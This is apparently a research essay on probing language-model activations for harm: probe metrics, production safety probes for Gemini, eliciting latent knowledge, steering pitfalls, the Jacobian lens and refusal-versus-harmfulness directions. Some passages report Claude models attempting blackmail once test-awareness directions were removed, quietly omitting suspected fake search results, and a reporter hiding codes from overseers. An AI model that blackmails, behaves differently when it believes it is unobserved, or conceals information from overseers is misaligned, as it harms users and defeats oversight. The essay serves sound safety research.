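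Description length measures how efficiently a probe learns. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and each new label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. With two equally common classes, sending 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If the probe gives each of the first 20 correct labels a probability of 0.5 and each later one 0.99, the total is about 34 bits. If it stays at 0.5 for the first 500, the total is about 507 bits, although its final accuracy is the same.

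Reblitz-Richardson proposes another measure, fragility, based on how much random noise can be added to the activations before a probe's accuracy falls below 60%. Peak probe accuracy was 74% to 75% whether the model was fine-tuned on moral stories, bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or non-moral text. But 10 of 16 layers were fragile after training on the bare statements, compared with 6 or 7 after training on the other texts. Fragility can mislead because activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same noise disturbs them less. A probe may also rely on a shortcut that is robust to noise.

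In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on four base models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, using several controls. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, and for each test held out one type of safe prompt along with its unsafe counterparts. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

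The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from another source. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They were much better at detecting an alarming subject than at detecting whether a request about it was harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of these errors may be labelling mistakes.

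Tsatsos's results also support the suspicion that thresholds caused part of the collapse in *False Sense of Security*. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts, although every probe still ranked the OR-Bench prompts better than chance.

How well a text-only baseline performs depends on the test. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word-count classifiers do well on some safety benchmarks, especially when distinctive keywords appear in both the training and test sets. They do much worse when researchers withhold those keywords or match the vocabulary of the two classes. Researchers can also control for vocabulary by comparing two models on the same texts. Li and colleagues did this with their clean and 4chan-trained models, and found a similar advantage for the 4chan-trained model on texts from a second toxicity dataset,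 Jigsaw.

The usual way to test transfer to new sources is to leave out one dataset at a time and train on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with detectors of malicious prompts, and their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.16 lower than in ordinary testing, according to a later paper by one of the same researchers. This drop is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, probably because the detectors trained on more datasets and the measure was AUROC instead of accuracy.

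*When Benchmarks Lie* also tried to identify the shortcuts by checking which sparse-autoencoder latents lost their weight in the classifier, or changed sign, when a dataset was left out. One shortcut was email formatting, which indicated that a text came from a collection of Enron emails. But these shortcuts did not cause the drop, so finding a dataset-specific cue does not show that it explains a failure.

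### When a probe misses a distinction

A probe can fail for several reasons other than a missing distinction. The model may encode the distinction nonlinearly, as in the simplified maze. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) addresses this with polynomial probes, which add products of activations to a linear probe's weighted sum.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used linear probes to predict how people sort texts into ten moral categories, such as care and harm, but the best model's R² was only 0.26. The model may lack much of the information needed to predict these judgements, or it may encode it nonlinearly or across several layers. Disagreement among the human raters would also lower the score, since no model can predict random variation in the labels. Stronger probes and repeated ratings would help separate these explanations.

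A probe's score also depends on which layer it uses. In Tsatsos's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were held out for testing. A study that examines only one layer, often the last, could easily miss a distinction that is clear in another. Searching all layers can inflate the score unless researchers choose the layer without using the test prompts, as Tsatsos did.

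A prompt can also contain evidence of harm in only a few tokens. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 consecutive harmful tokens a score of 5 and every other token −0.5, and flags prompts whose average score is above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 0.6, so the probe flags it. In a 100,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.5, so the probe misses the same request. Using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead gives a score of 5 for both prompts.

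Google DeepMind encountered this problem when building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, and a rolling attention probe does this within ten-token windows and takes the highest result. The last column of the table covers attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story:

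| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Benign security requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 10.1% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
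| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 14.1% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Except where stated, the probes trained only on short prompts. The activations for long prompts must have contained enough information to detect nearly all the attacks, because the attention probe found them after training on long prompts. The rolling probe is attractive because it does almost as well without this training, which cost 22 times as much. But relying on the highest score can cause false alarms, since a long prompt has many places where one could occur. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

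Too few labels can make a probe miss a distinction or make its score look more certain than it is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports probes that reached 100% accuracy on moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, but each foundation had only 8 to 16 test examples. Even a perfect score on 16 examples is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The paper therefore treats the result as a sign that the foundations are easy to decode, not as a precise measurement.

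### Probes built to generalise

Researchers have tried to make probes more reliable by improving the training data, combining tokens in better ways and changing the prompt. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) concentrated on the data in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. To detect conversations that could have serious consequences, they had GPT-4o write examples in varied styles and languages. Their first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples dominated by such words.

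Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with these examples reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, including real medical notes and mental health conversations. Some of the datasets contain only medical text, so a probe that merely recognised medical subjects would not do well on them. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the results further.

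The best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of low-stakes ones. The best language model monitor caught 55% but needed far more computation. A single word could mislead the probe, which flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit" but not the same question without "emergency". A conversation can also be high-stakes without being harmful, as when someone asks for urgent medical advice. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, although human reviewers largely agreed with its labels.

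In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input and took the activations at the end of that instruction. They tested this on three models with 13 benchmarks, leaving out one dataset at a time. Asking whether the input was malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma and 0.006 for Qwen, whose AUROC was already high.

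Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well as naming the real categories, so the gain can't depend on mentioning malice. Naming the categories did work better at strict thresholds, where false alarms must be rare. An irrelevant sentence didn't help Llama and helped Gemma less. In Gemma, the instruction to classify seems to bring the directions for different attack datasets closer together. A probe tested on a source left out of its training improved from 0.74 to 0.93.

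David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. Leaving out a dataset removes cues found only in that dataset, but attacks from many sources can share a style that the probe could still use. The test also compares every dataset's attacks with the same benign prompts, so the probe could still benefit from general differences between attacks and ordinary chat.

The comparison is harder for the Gemini probes because their training and test data include harmless questions about past security breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks. The rolling attention probe flagged only 6.7% of the short harmless requests of this kind and missed 8.6% of short attacks. A simple keyword detector would probably do much worse, but the main comparison doesn't include one, only probes and language models. The probe missed 26% of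 attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those disguised in a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and diverse training data, and report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang et al.) describes superficial learning as inherent to probing. Given these results, that claim looks too strong, because probes can separate prompts with similar vocabulary when their training data includes difficult harmless examples. But the paper's criticism of ordinary benchmark scores still holds, and a probe that works on new datasets may depend on a cue that happens to be widespread.

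Gemini and the Llama model that McKenzie and colleagues used are also chat models. Tsatsos's base models are better evidence about predictive training, and in those models the probes' advantage over text alone on new prompts ranged from only 0.03 to 0.20. A better test would train probes on base models, using difficult harmless examples from many sources, then compare them with untrained networks and text-only classifiers on a source none of them had seen.

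## Does the model represent harm, or what people write about harm?

A probe that works on reworded prompts and new sources may still have found a feature for what people call harmful rather than for harm. The two usually coincide, and people write both the training text and the labels. When what people call harmful differs from what is harmful, a safety filter has to detect the actual harm.

### The optimistic argument

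Some writers expect a capable text predictor to learn the distinctions that safety requires. Their argument has three premises:

1. Norms shape human text.
2. A model can't predict such text well without modelling the norms.
3. Whatever a model has to model, it represents in a form that people can find and use.

In the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, Harry Law argues for the first two. An excuse, for example, only makes sense if the speaker accepts a standard and has broken it, so a model that predicts how people respond to excuses has to learn something about standards. Law calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what they consider reasonable, and he thinks later training mostly selects from it. He grants that a system can model norms without being bound by them. That objection concerns the system's behaviour.

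There is some evidence for the second premise. Law cites a 2026 comparison in which base models beat their post-trained versions by nearly ten to one at predicting how people play repeated strategic games. *Are base models aligned by default?*, a small experiment, tested his claim on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of 28 scenarios, a user asked an AI agent for something dubious, such as a phishing email. The prompt then ended with "As a moral person, I would choose to", "As an immoral person, I would choose to", or just "I would choose to". The experiment measured how the model divided its probability between verbs like "refuse" and verbs like "write".

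The share of refusing verbs differed between the moral and immoral prompts by 0.04 in the smallest model and 0.81 in the largest. Larger models evidently distinguish more sharply between what a moral and an immoral character would do. When the prompt described no character, the share of refusing verbs rose from 0.37 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.76 at 14 billion. However, the two kinds of verb together received only about 15% of the largest model's probability. Recent web text also contains many chatbot refusals, so a prompt that begins "A user asks me to" may lead the model to imitate a chatbot.

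The third premise doesn't follow from the second. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody would know where to look for them.

Wentworth is optimistic because real networks are too small to predict in this way and need summaries. He calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The concept "tree" leaves out the positions of the tree's molecules, because noise wipes out their effect on anything distant. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learning systems will arrive at the same summaries, which are also the ones people use. This would explain why image networks often have a single neuron or direction for a familiar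 object.

In 2020, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He gave the whole path from there to an aligned AI about a 10% chance of working in the short term. He has since become more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and less confident that values themselves are.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't determine which abstraction a text predictor will learn. A poison affects distant text mostly through what people notice and believe about it. If nobody has noticed the poisoning, the summary that best predicts distant text is "people consider this safe".

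### A solvent that everyone calls safe

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what authors write, even when they are ignorant, mistaken or divided. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on text from before 1931, whose authors were ignorant of later events. The Decoder reports in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* that the model's answers describe a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. These are poor descriptions of the world but reasonable predictions of what someone in 1930 would have written. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise defined truth by frequency in their toy language.

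Suppose that almost every text about a cleaning solvent, S, calls it safe. A paper on metabolism reports that the body converts S into a compound, P, and a toxicology textbook explains that P destroys nerves. No author has connected the two. "Solvent S is" continues with "safe" 99% of the time and "toxic" 1%. A model that predicts these frequencies has an average loss of 0.08 bits on the next word. A model that infers from the chemistry that S is toxic, and gives "toxic" a probability of 90%, has a loss of 3.29 bits, so training strongly discourages the right answer.

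The loss depends only on the prediction, so a model could predict "safe" and still represent the danger internally. It might do so by applying a general rule to S, that a substance is dangerous if the body turns it into a poison. The model could have learned this rule because it helps predict text about many other substances. But if no text about S depends on the danger, training doesn't reward the model for applying the rule to S.

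Assume that the model does represent the danger. Its activations then contain a feature C for whether people call a substance dangerous and a feature D for whether its chemistry makes it dangerous:

| Substance | C | D | Label for training the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | +1 | +1 | Dangerous |
| Olive oil | −1 | −1 | Safe |
| Solvent S | −1 | +1 | None |

Suppose C is three times as strong as D, so the activations are z = (3C, D). C equals D on every labelled substance, so any probe whose weights satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives each dangerous substance a score of +1 and each safe one a score of −1. All these probes have the same loss and an AUROC of 1. Probe training usually favours small weights, and the smallest that satisfy the equation are w = (0.3, 0.1). With these weights, solvent S scores −0.8, so the probe classifies it as safe with some confidence. If D were three times as strong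 as C instead, S would score +0.8.

C is probably the stronger feature in a real model, because what people say about a substance affects the next word in almost every text that mentions it, while an unnoticed danger rarely does. In the toy network of Liu, Liu and Gore, more frequent features tended to have longer directions.

More labels from toxicologists who had read the same literature would not help. They would label S safe, and that label would push the probe further towards C. Matching the vocabulary of the two classes or testing on new sources would not help either, because the labels would still come from people who share the mistake.

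Researchers could separate C from D with labels that the people who wrote the training text did not have. For example, they could test the probe on substances whose toxicity was discovered only after the model's training data ended. They could also invent two solvents and write a passage in which everyone calls both safe, but the body converts only one into a known poison. A probe that reads D should score the two differently. Different scores would show that the model can connect facts in the same prompt, which is easier than connecting facts from separate training documents.

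The 1930 model would allow a larger test. Its release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern twin with the same architecture and training compute. Researchers could train a danger probe on each model, using substances on which 1930 opinion matches current knowledge, and then test it on substances that writers in 1930 wrongly considered safe. If the older model's probe flagged these, it would be good evidence for a feature that goes beyond opinion. If only the modern twin's probe flagged them, the probes probably follow opinion, provided the older model can answer questions about the relevant chemistry. If it can't, it may be unable to work out the danger.

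### Translating the model's knowledge or imitating a judge

Researchers call the general form of this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the forecasts. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it should contain information about the theft.

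Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of what happened into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the diamond is stolen but the video still shows it in place, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

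The translator and the simulator have the same loss because they agree on every training case. If people mislabeled some cases, the simulator would have the lower loss because it would reproduce their mistakes. In the solvent example, a probe that reads D is a translator and a probe that reads C is a simulator.

Simulation is probably easier in a language model than in the vault. The vault's reporter would need its own model of human judgement, but a language model has already learned to predict what people say, so its reporter may only have to extract that prediction.

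*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves two results. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce an imitator. For instance, a model that learns to check code from an engineer's correct labels might learn to predict the engineer's verdict, and so miss bugs too subtle for the engineer.

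The second result assumes that the training method is not biased towards any particular optimal agent, and it doesn't establish how likely an imitator is. Real training is biased, for example towards small weights in the solvent example, and such biases could favour either outcome. The theorems cover training that evaluates an agent only on its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, but if these methods include a probe trained on human labels, the same ambiguity arises.

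Wentworth raises the related concern that any data about what people want also reflects how it was collected, so a model may learn the collection process instead of the values. He hopes for data that is good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to work out the process, though he concedes that such data may not exist. On both accounts, random mistakes by labellers matter less than errors they share, such as a belief that S is safe, because a model can learn shared errors.

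One response is to get labels from better-informed people. In the vault example, the person who devised a trick could label the result, or AI assistants could help people understand what happened. The reporter might then simulate a better-informed person. Simulating that person would be enough for solvent S if one toxicologist had tested it, but not for a hazard that depends on something no human understands.

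Other proposals try to make training favour the translator even when both reporters fit the labels. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the organisation behind the original report describes a competition that attracted 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It presents counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the submissions. The table includes ideas from both the report and the competition:

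| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise complex reporters. | A translator does not need a complete model of human reasoning. | If the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, translation may be more complex than simulation. |
| Penalise computation. | The predictor has already worked out what happened. | Simulating people may also be cheap on the training cases. |
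| Penalise reliance on the predictor's late results. | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video. | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear that a theft will happen. |
| Penalise answers that conflict across cases. | A simulator treats each case separately. | A more elaborate simulator can keep its answers consistent. |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. | A simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. | A simulator can vary its answers at random. |
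| Reward answers that are useful to another AI. | True answers carry useful information. | The reporter can hide a code in its wording or in answers that people cannot check. |

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails. Many of the rejected proposals might still work in practice. Christiano and colleagues even consider it plausible that simply training on easy cases would produce a translator. They are most hopeful about penalising computation, because cleverly chosen training cases might make simulation require too much computation.

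Two of the proposals have close equivalents in probing. Avoiding late results corresponds to probing a middle layer, where the model may have computed the chemistry of S but not yet the author's next word. But if the text is a cheerful brochure, its style may reveal the author's opinion of S long before the model has computed the chemistry.

The other equivalent is to search for consistent answers, as Sadiekh and colleagues do. A probe for what people call dangerous can be just as consistent about "Yes" and "No" as a probe for danger. A stricter search could also require that the answers to "The body turns S into P", "P is a poison" and "S is safe" be consistent with each other. People who believe all three contradict themselves, so a simple simulator would fail this test. A more elaborate one could pass by denying that the body turns S into P.

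### Norms depend partly on what people accept

The gap between a fact and what people say about it may be smaller for norms. Everyone can be wrong about whether a solvent damages nerves. But if everyone in a town considers queue-jumping rude, it is rude there, and text that records their disapproval is direct evidence of the norm. A feature that represents what people condemn may therefore be close to what a developer needs for manners, customs and many rules of cooperation.

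However, what people accept changes over time. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) describes societies as organised around shared judgements that keep changing, and argues that AI systems should be able to adapt to them. She considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient. A fixed training corpus has the same weakness. The chat version of the 1930 model, for example, learned to follow instructions partly from old etiquette manuals, so it may represent the manners of 1930 accurately and still give bad advice today.

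Communities also disagree. Suppose one community writes 80% of the text about some act and condemns it 90% of the time, while another writes the remaining 20% and condemns it 10% of the time. Overall, 74% of the judgements condemn the act. A model that represents only this average has a loss of 0.83 bits per judgement, compared with 0.47 bits for a model that recognises which community wrote the text. Predictive training therefore favours a model that distinguishes the two norms, at least where the text reveals which community wrote it.

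A probe trained on one community's labels may merge different communities' norms. The wellbeing labels in ETHICS, for instance, reflect a US perspective, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has learned what people elsewhere would say, or whether the probe would detect it. Better measurement also can't settle which community's norm a filter should enforce.

A practice can also be harmful when it is widely accepted. Authors in a society that accepts slavery may write about it as ordinary business, but enslaved people still suffer and may leave few texts. A model trained on these authors' writing could represent their norms accurately but miss the harm.

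Whether an act breaks a norm that nearly everyone accepts can depend on facts that nobody has noticed. Almost all communities condemn poisoning customers, and a language model can learn this from plenty of text. But whether selling solvent S poisons customers depends on what the body does with S. If nobody has noticed the harm, a filter that relies on what people say about S would allow the sale.

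## Whether encoded distinctions affect behaviour, and what later training changes

A distinction encoded in a model's activations affects the model's behaviour only if later computations use it, but a safety filter can read it either way.

A component in a later layer responds to a weighted sum of the activations, r·z. Adding αv to the activations changes that sum by α(r·v). If r·v is zero for every later component, the direction v has no effect on the output, even if a probe along v has an AUROC of 1. Such a direction can be a by-product of other computation. For example, the activations at the end of a prompt may contain information about the word "ammonia" that a probe can read. If the later layers attend back to the word itself, they may not use this information.

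### Changing the activations

Steering, removing a direction and swapping activations all test whether a model uses a distinction, but each can mislead.

Steering can push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a later unit outputs ReLU(r·z − 5), and r·z stays between −2 and 2 on real prompts, so the unit always outputs zero. A steering vector that raises r·z by 8 activates it on every prompt, and the model's output then changes through a unit that has no effect in ordinary use. A long steering vector can also shrink the original content of the activations. If the original activations have length 10 and the added vector is perpendicular to them with length 30, rescaling the sum to length 10 leaves the original content at 32% of its former size. The model may then refuse or ramble because it has lost most of the prompt.

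Random vectors of the same length are a good control for crowding out, but they would rarely activate the silent unit. A better safeguard is to keep the added vector no larger than the natural difference between hazardous and safe prompts along the same direction.

Removing a direction can fail to show that a model uses it. If the model holds two copies of a hazard signal and either is enough, deleting one doesn't change the output. Removal can also change the output when the model doesn't use the removed direction, because directions overlap in superposition. If the directions for "toxic fumes" and "cleaning" have a cosine of 0.6, removing the first weakens the second by 36%, which may be what changes the output.

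Swapping activations between matched inputs avoids extreme values. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to match. But the swap transfers everything that differs between the prompts. Between "mix the bleach with water" and "mix the bleach with ammonia", it transfers information about the word as well as the danger. A swap in a late layer may transfer only the finished answer, and swapping only some of the activations can create a combination that no real prompt produces.

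### What a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combined several of these tests on Anthropic's Claude models. They wanted to know which internal representations a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W · norm(Jz)

The matrix J estimates how a small change in the activations z at one layer changes the last-layer activations at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The function norm rescales the result, and W turns it into word scores. A high score means the activations tend to make the model output the word at some point, not necessarily next.

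Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so they were not just replacing a finished answer.

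In another experiment, a readable label affected a model's behaviour in some tasks but not in others. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish or other languages and replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The lens showed the language's name at similar rates in all of these tasks, so reading the activations alone could not have revealed the difference. The test covered only eight passages, but the contrast was almost complete.

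A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues took the mean activations for prompts about a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts to see how much of the concept is reportable. They split the resulting vector into a sparse combination of lens directions, which they call its J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component held 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping one concept's J-space component for another's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped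 the remainder at the same length. The remainder's effect vanished when they held the relevant J-space values fixed, because it depended on later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

This may help explain why probe scores and steering results so often conflict. Many studies also find their directions by subtracting means. If harm has a similar split, most of such a direction could help a probe while having little influence on what the model says about harm. But nobody has measured the split for harm, and the part with little influence on what the model says may still affect its other behaviour.

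A model's failure to mention a hazard is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the distinction. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results designed to manipulate it. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but the model left the results out of its reply without mentioning any suspicion. Asking directly is a fairer test than waiting for the model to mention the hazard, because the question can make information reportable, as it did with line lengths. Even then, a truthful "no" may mean only that the information is somewhere the model can't access when it reports.

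That audit did not test whether the suspicion caused the omission, but the researchers looked for a causal effect in another scenario. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for words that mark a situation as artificial. The distinction between a test and a real situation therefore seems to have influenced its behaviour, although the model still declined on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

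The lens cannot rule out that something alarming is going on in the model. It finds only concepts with a single-token name, which many technical hazards lack. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does.

### Recognising harm without refusing, and refusing without recognising harm

Researchers most often use refusal as the sign that a chat model has recognised harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Llama-2-Chat (7B), Llama-3-Instruct (8B) and Qwen2-Instruct (7B), all trained to refuse harmful requests.

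The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed markers that separate the request from the reply. At each position they computed

s = cos(z, m₁) − cos(z, m₀)

where m₁ is the mean for harmful requests that the model refused and m₀ the mean for harmless requests that it accepted. A positive s places a request on the harmful side. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, because there harm and refusal come apart.

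At the end of the request, the model's mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests that the model had refused were closer to the harmless mean, and harmful requests that it had accepted were on average closer to the harmful mean. At the end of the markers, the mistakes grouped by whether the model had refused or accepted the request, though in Llama-2 this happened only in the later layers.

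The averages conceal a large difference between the two kinds of mistake. The table shows how often the sign of s at the end of the request, averaged over layers, matched the request's true label:

| Model | Harmless requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 91.6% | 54.6% |

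There is therefore good evidence that a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Only Llama-2 clearly shows the reverse, accepting requests that it represents as harmful. In the other two models, over 40% of the accepted harmful requests fell on the harmless side of the threshold, so the models may have accepted many of them because they did not represent the harm. Some may also have fallen on that side because the researchers set the threshold at zero for simplicity.

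Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the models use these signals. Their harmfulness direction was the difference between the two means at the end of the request, and their refusal direction was the corresponding difference at the end of the markers. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other models. Someone running only an ordinary steering test would have concluded that both directions do the same thing.

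To separate recognising harm from refusing, the researchers asked a question to which the two would produce opposite answers. After a harmless request, they asked the models whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

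The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the same direction also makes the model refuse ordinary requests. A general push towards agreement would explain "Certainly", but not those refusals. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction promotes words like "No", it would keep the answer at "No" even if it had also changed the model's assessment of harm. A fairer test would use neutral answers, such as two arbitrary letters that swap meanings between trials.

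Refusal rates thus depend on at least what the model encodes about a request and how it has been trained to respond. If a change to a model alters its refusal rate, that doesn't show that the model has become better or worse at distinguishing harmful requests. For example, the directions from Olmo 3's checkpoints that changed its refusal rate could have affected either what it encoded or how it responded. Refusals are also of little use for studying base models, which haven't been trained to refuse.

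### What later training does to existing features

Safety training could remove a harmful tendency from a model, or it could leave the underlying mechanism in place and change when the model uses it. An early result supported the second possibility. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation made GPT-2 less toxic by teaching it to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text, which remained in the model.

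Training a model to accept harmful requests can also leave its features in place. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their chat models on small sets of harmful examples, the models began to accept harmful requests that were not in those sets, but the harmfulness signal at the end of such requests hardly changed.

Post-training can also change when a distinction becomes readable. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, reports that the J-space already exists in the pretrained model. In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising it. In the post-trained model, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the lens while the model is still processing the user's message, whereas in the pretrained model they appear only once it starts to write a reply.

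We would expect this if next-token training rewards a model for working out a danger only when the danger affects the text that follows. But this is only one example, and the pretrained model may have encoded the danger earlier in a form the lens can't detect. If the pattern is general, a filter applied to a base model's activations at the end of a user's message could miss hazards that the same filter would catch in the chat version.

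Developers can also deliberately add distinctions to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when no one interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the new directions largely undid the improvement. Because the researchers added and then removed the representations, this is stronger evidence that the model uses them than a probe score would be.

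### Models that behave alike but differ inside

If safety training mainly changes how a model responds, two models could refuse equally often and still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model received safety training on 1,000 prompts. The other was first trained to give harmful answers to those prompts and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests on average.

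The researchers gave each model 800 further prompts, applied the Jacobian lens at four points in each reply, and took the 20 highest-scoring words at each point. Another language model judged whether each word named a concrete harmful goal, or a means to one, that was relevant to the prompt. It separately counted words that expressed recognition of harm or a safety measure. The judge was not shown which model a word came from. Human annotators checked 110 words that the judge had marked as explicit hazards and confirmed 107.

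At all three model sizes, the copies with a harmful past had more harmful words in their lists. Over the middle and later layers, the difference averaged about 0.07 words per list in the smallest model, 0.11 in the mid-sized one and 0.07 in the largest. It was close to zero in the first layer and reached 0.26 near the middle of the 4B model. The pattern varied by type of hazard. In the 7B model, for example, the copy with a harmful past had more words about self-harm but fewer about cyberattacks and hate.

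The copies also responded differently to a further round of identical harmful training. At the first measurement, compliance with harmful requests had risen more in the copies with a harmful past than in the other copies, by 7, 12 and 4 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. The gap in the 4B model later disappeared. The 4-point gap in the 7B model could easily be chance, because that model's results varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs.

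The size of the measured internal difference depends on the tool. A simpler lens, which assumes that all layers use the same directions as the last one, showed smaller differences in the two larger models and none in the smallest. The difference persisted when Yang and colleagues used one lens for both copies, so it doesn't come from fitting a separate lens to each.

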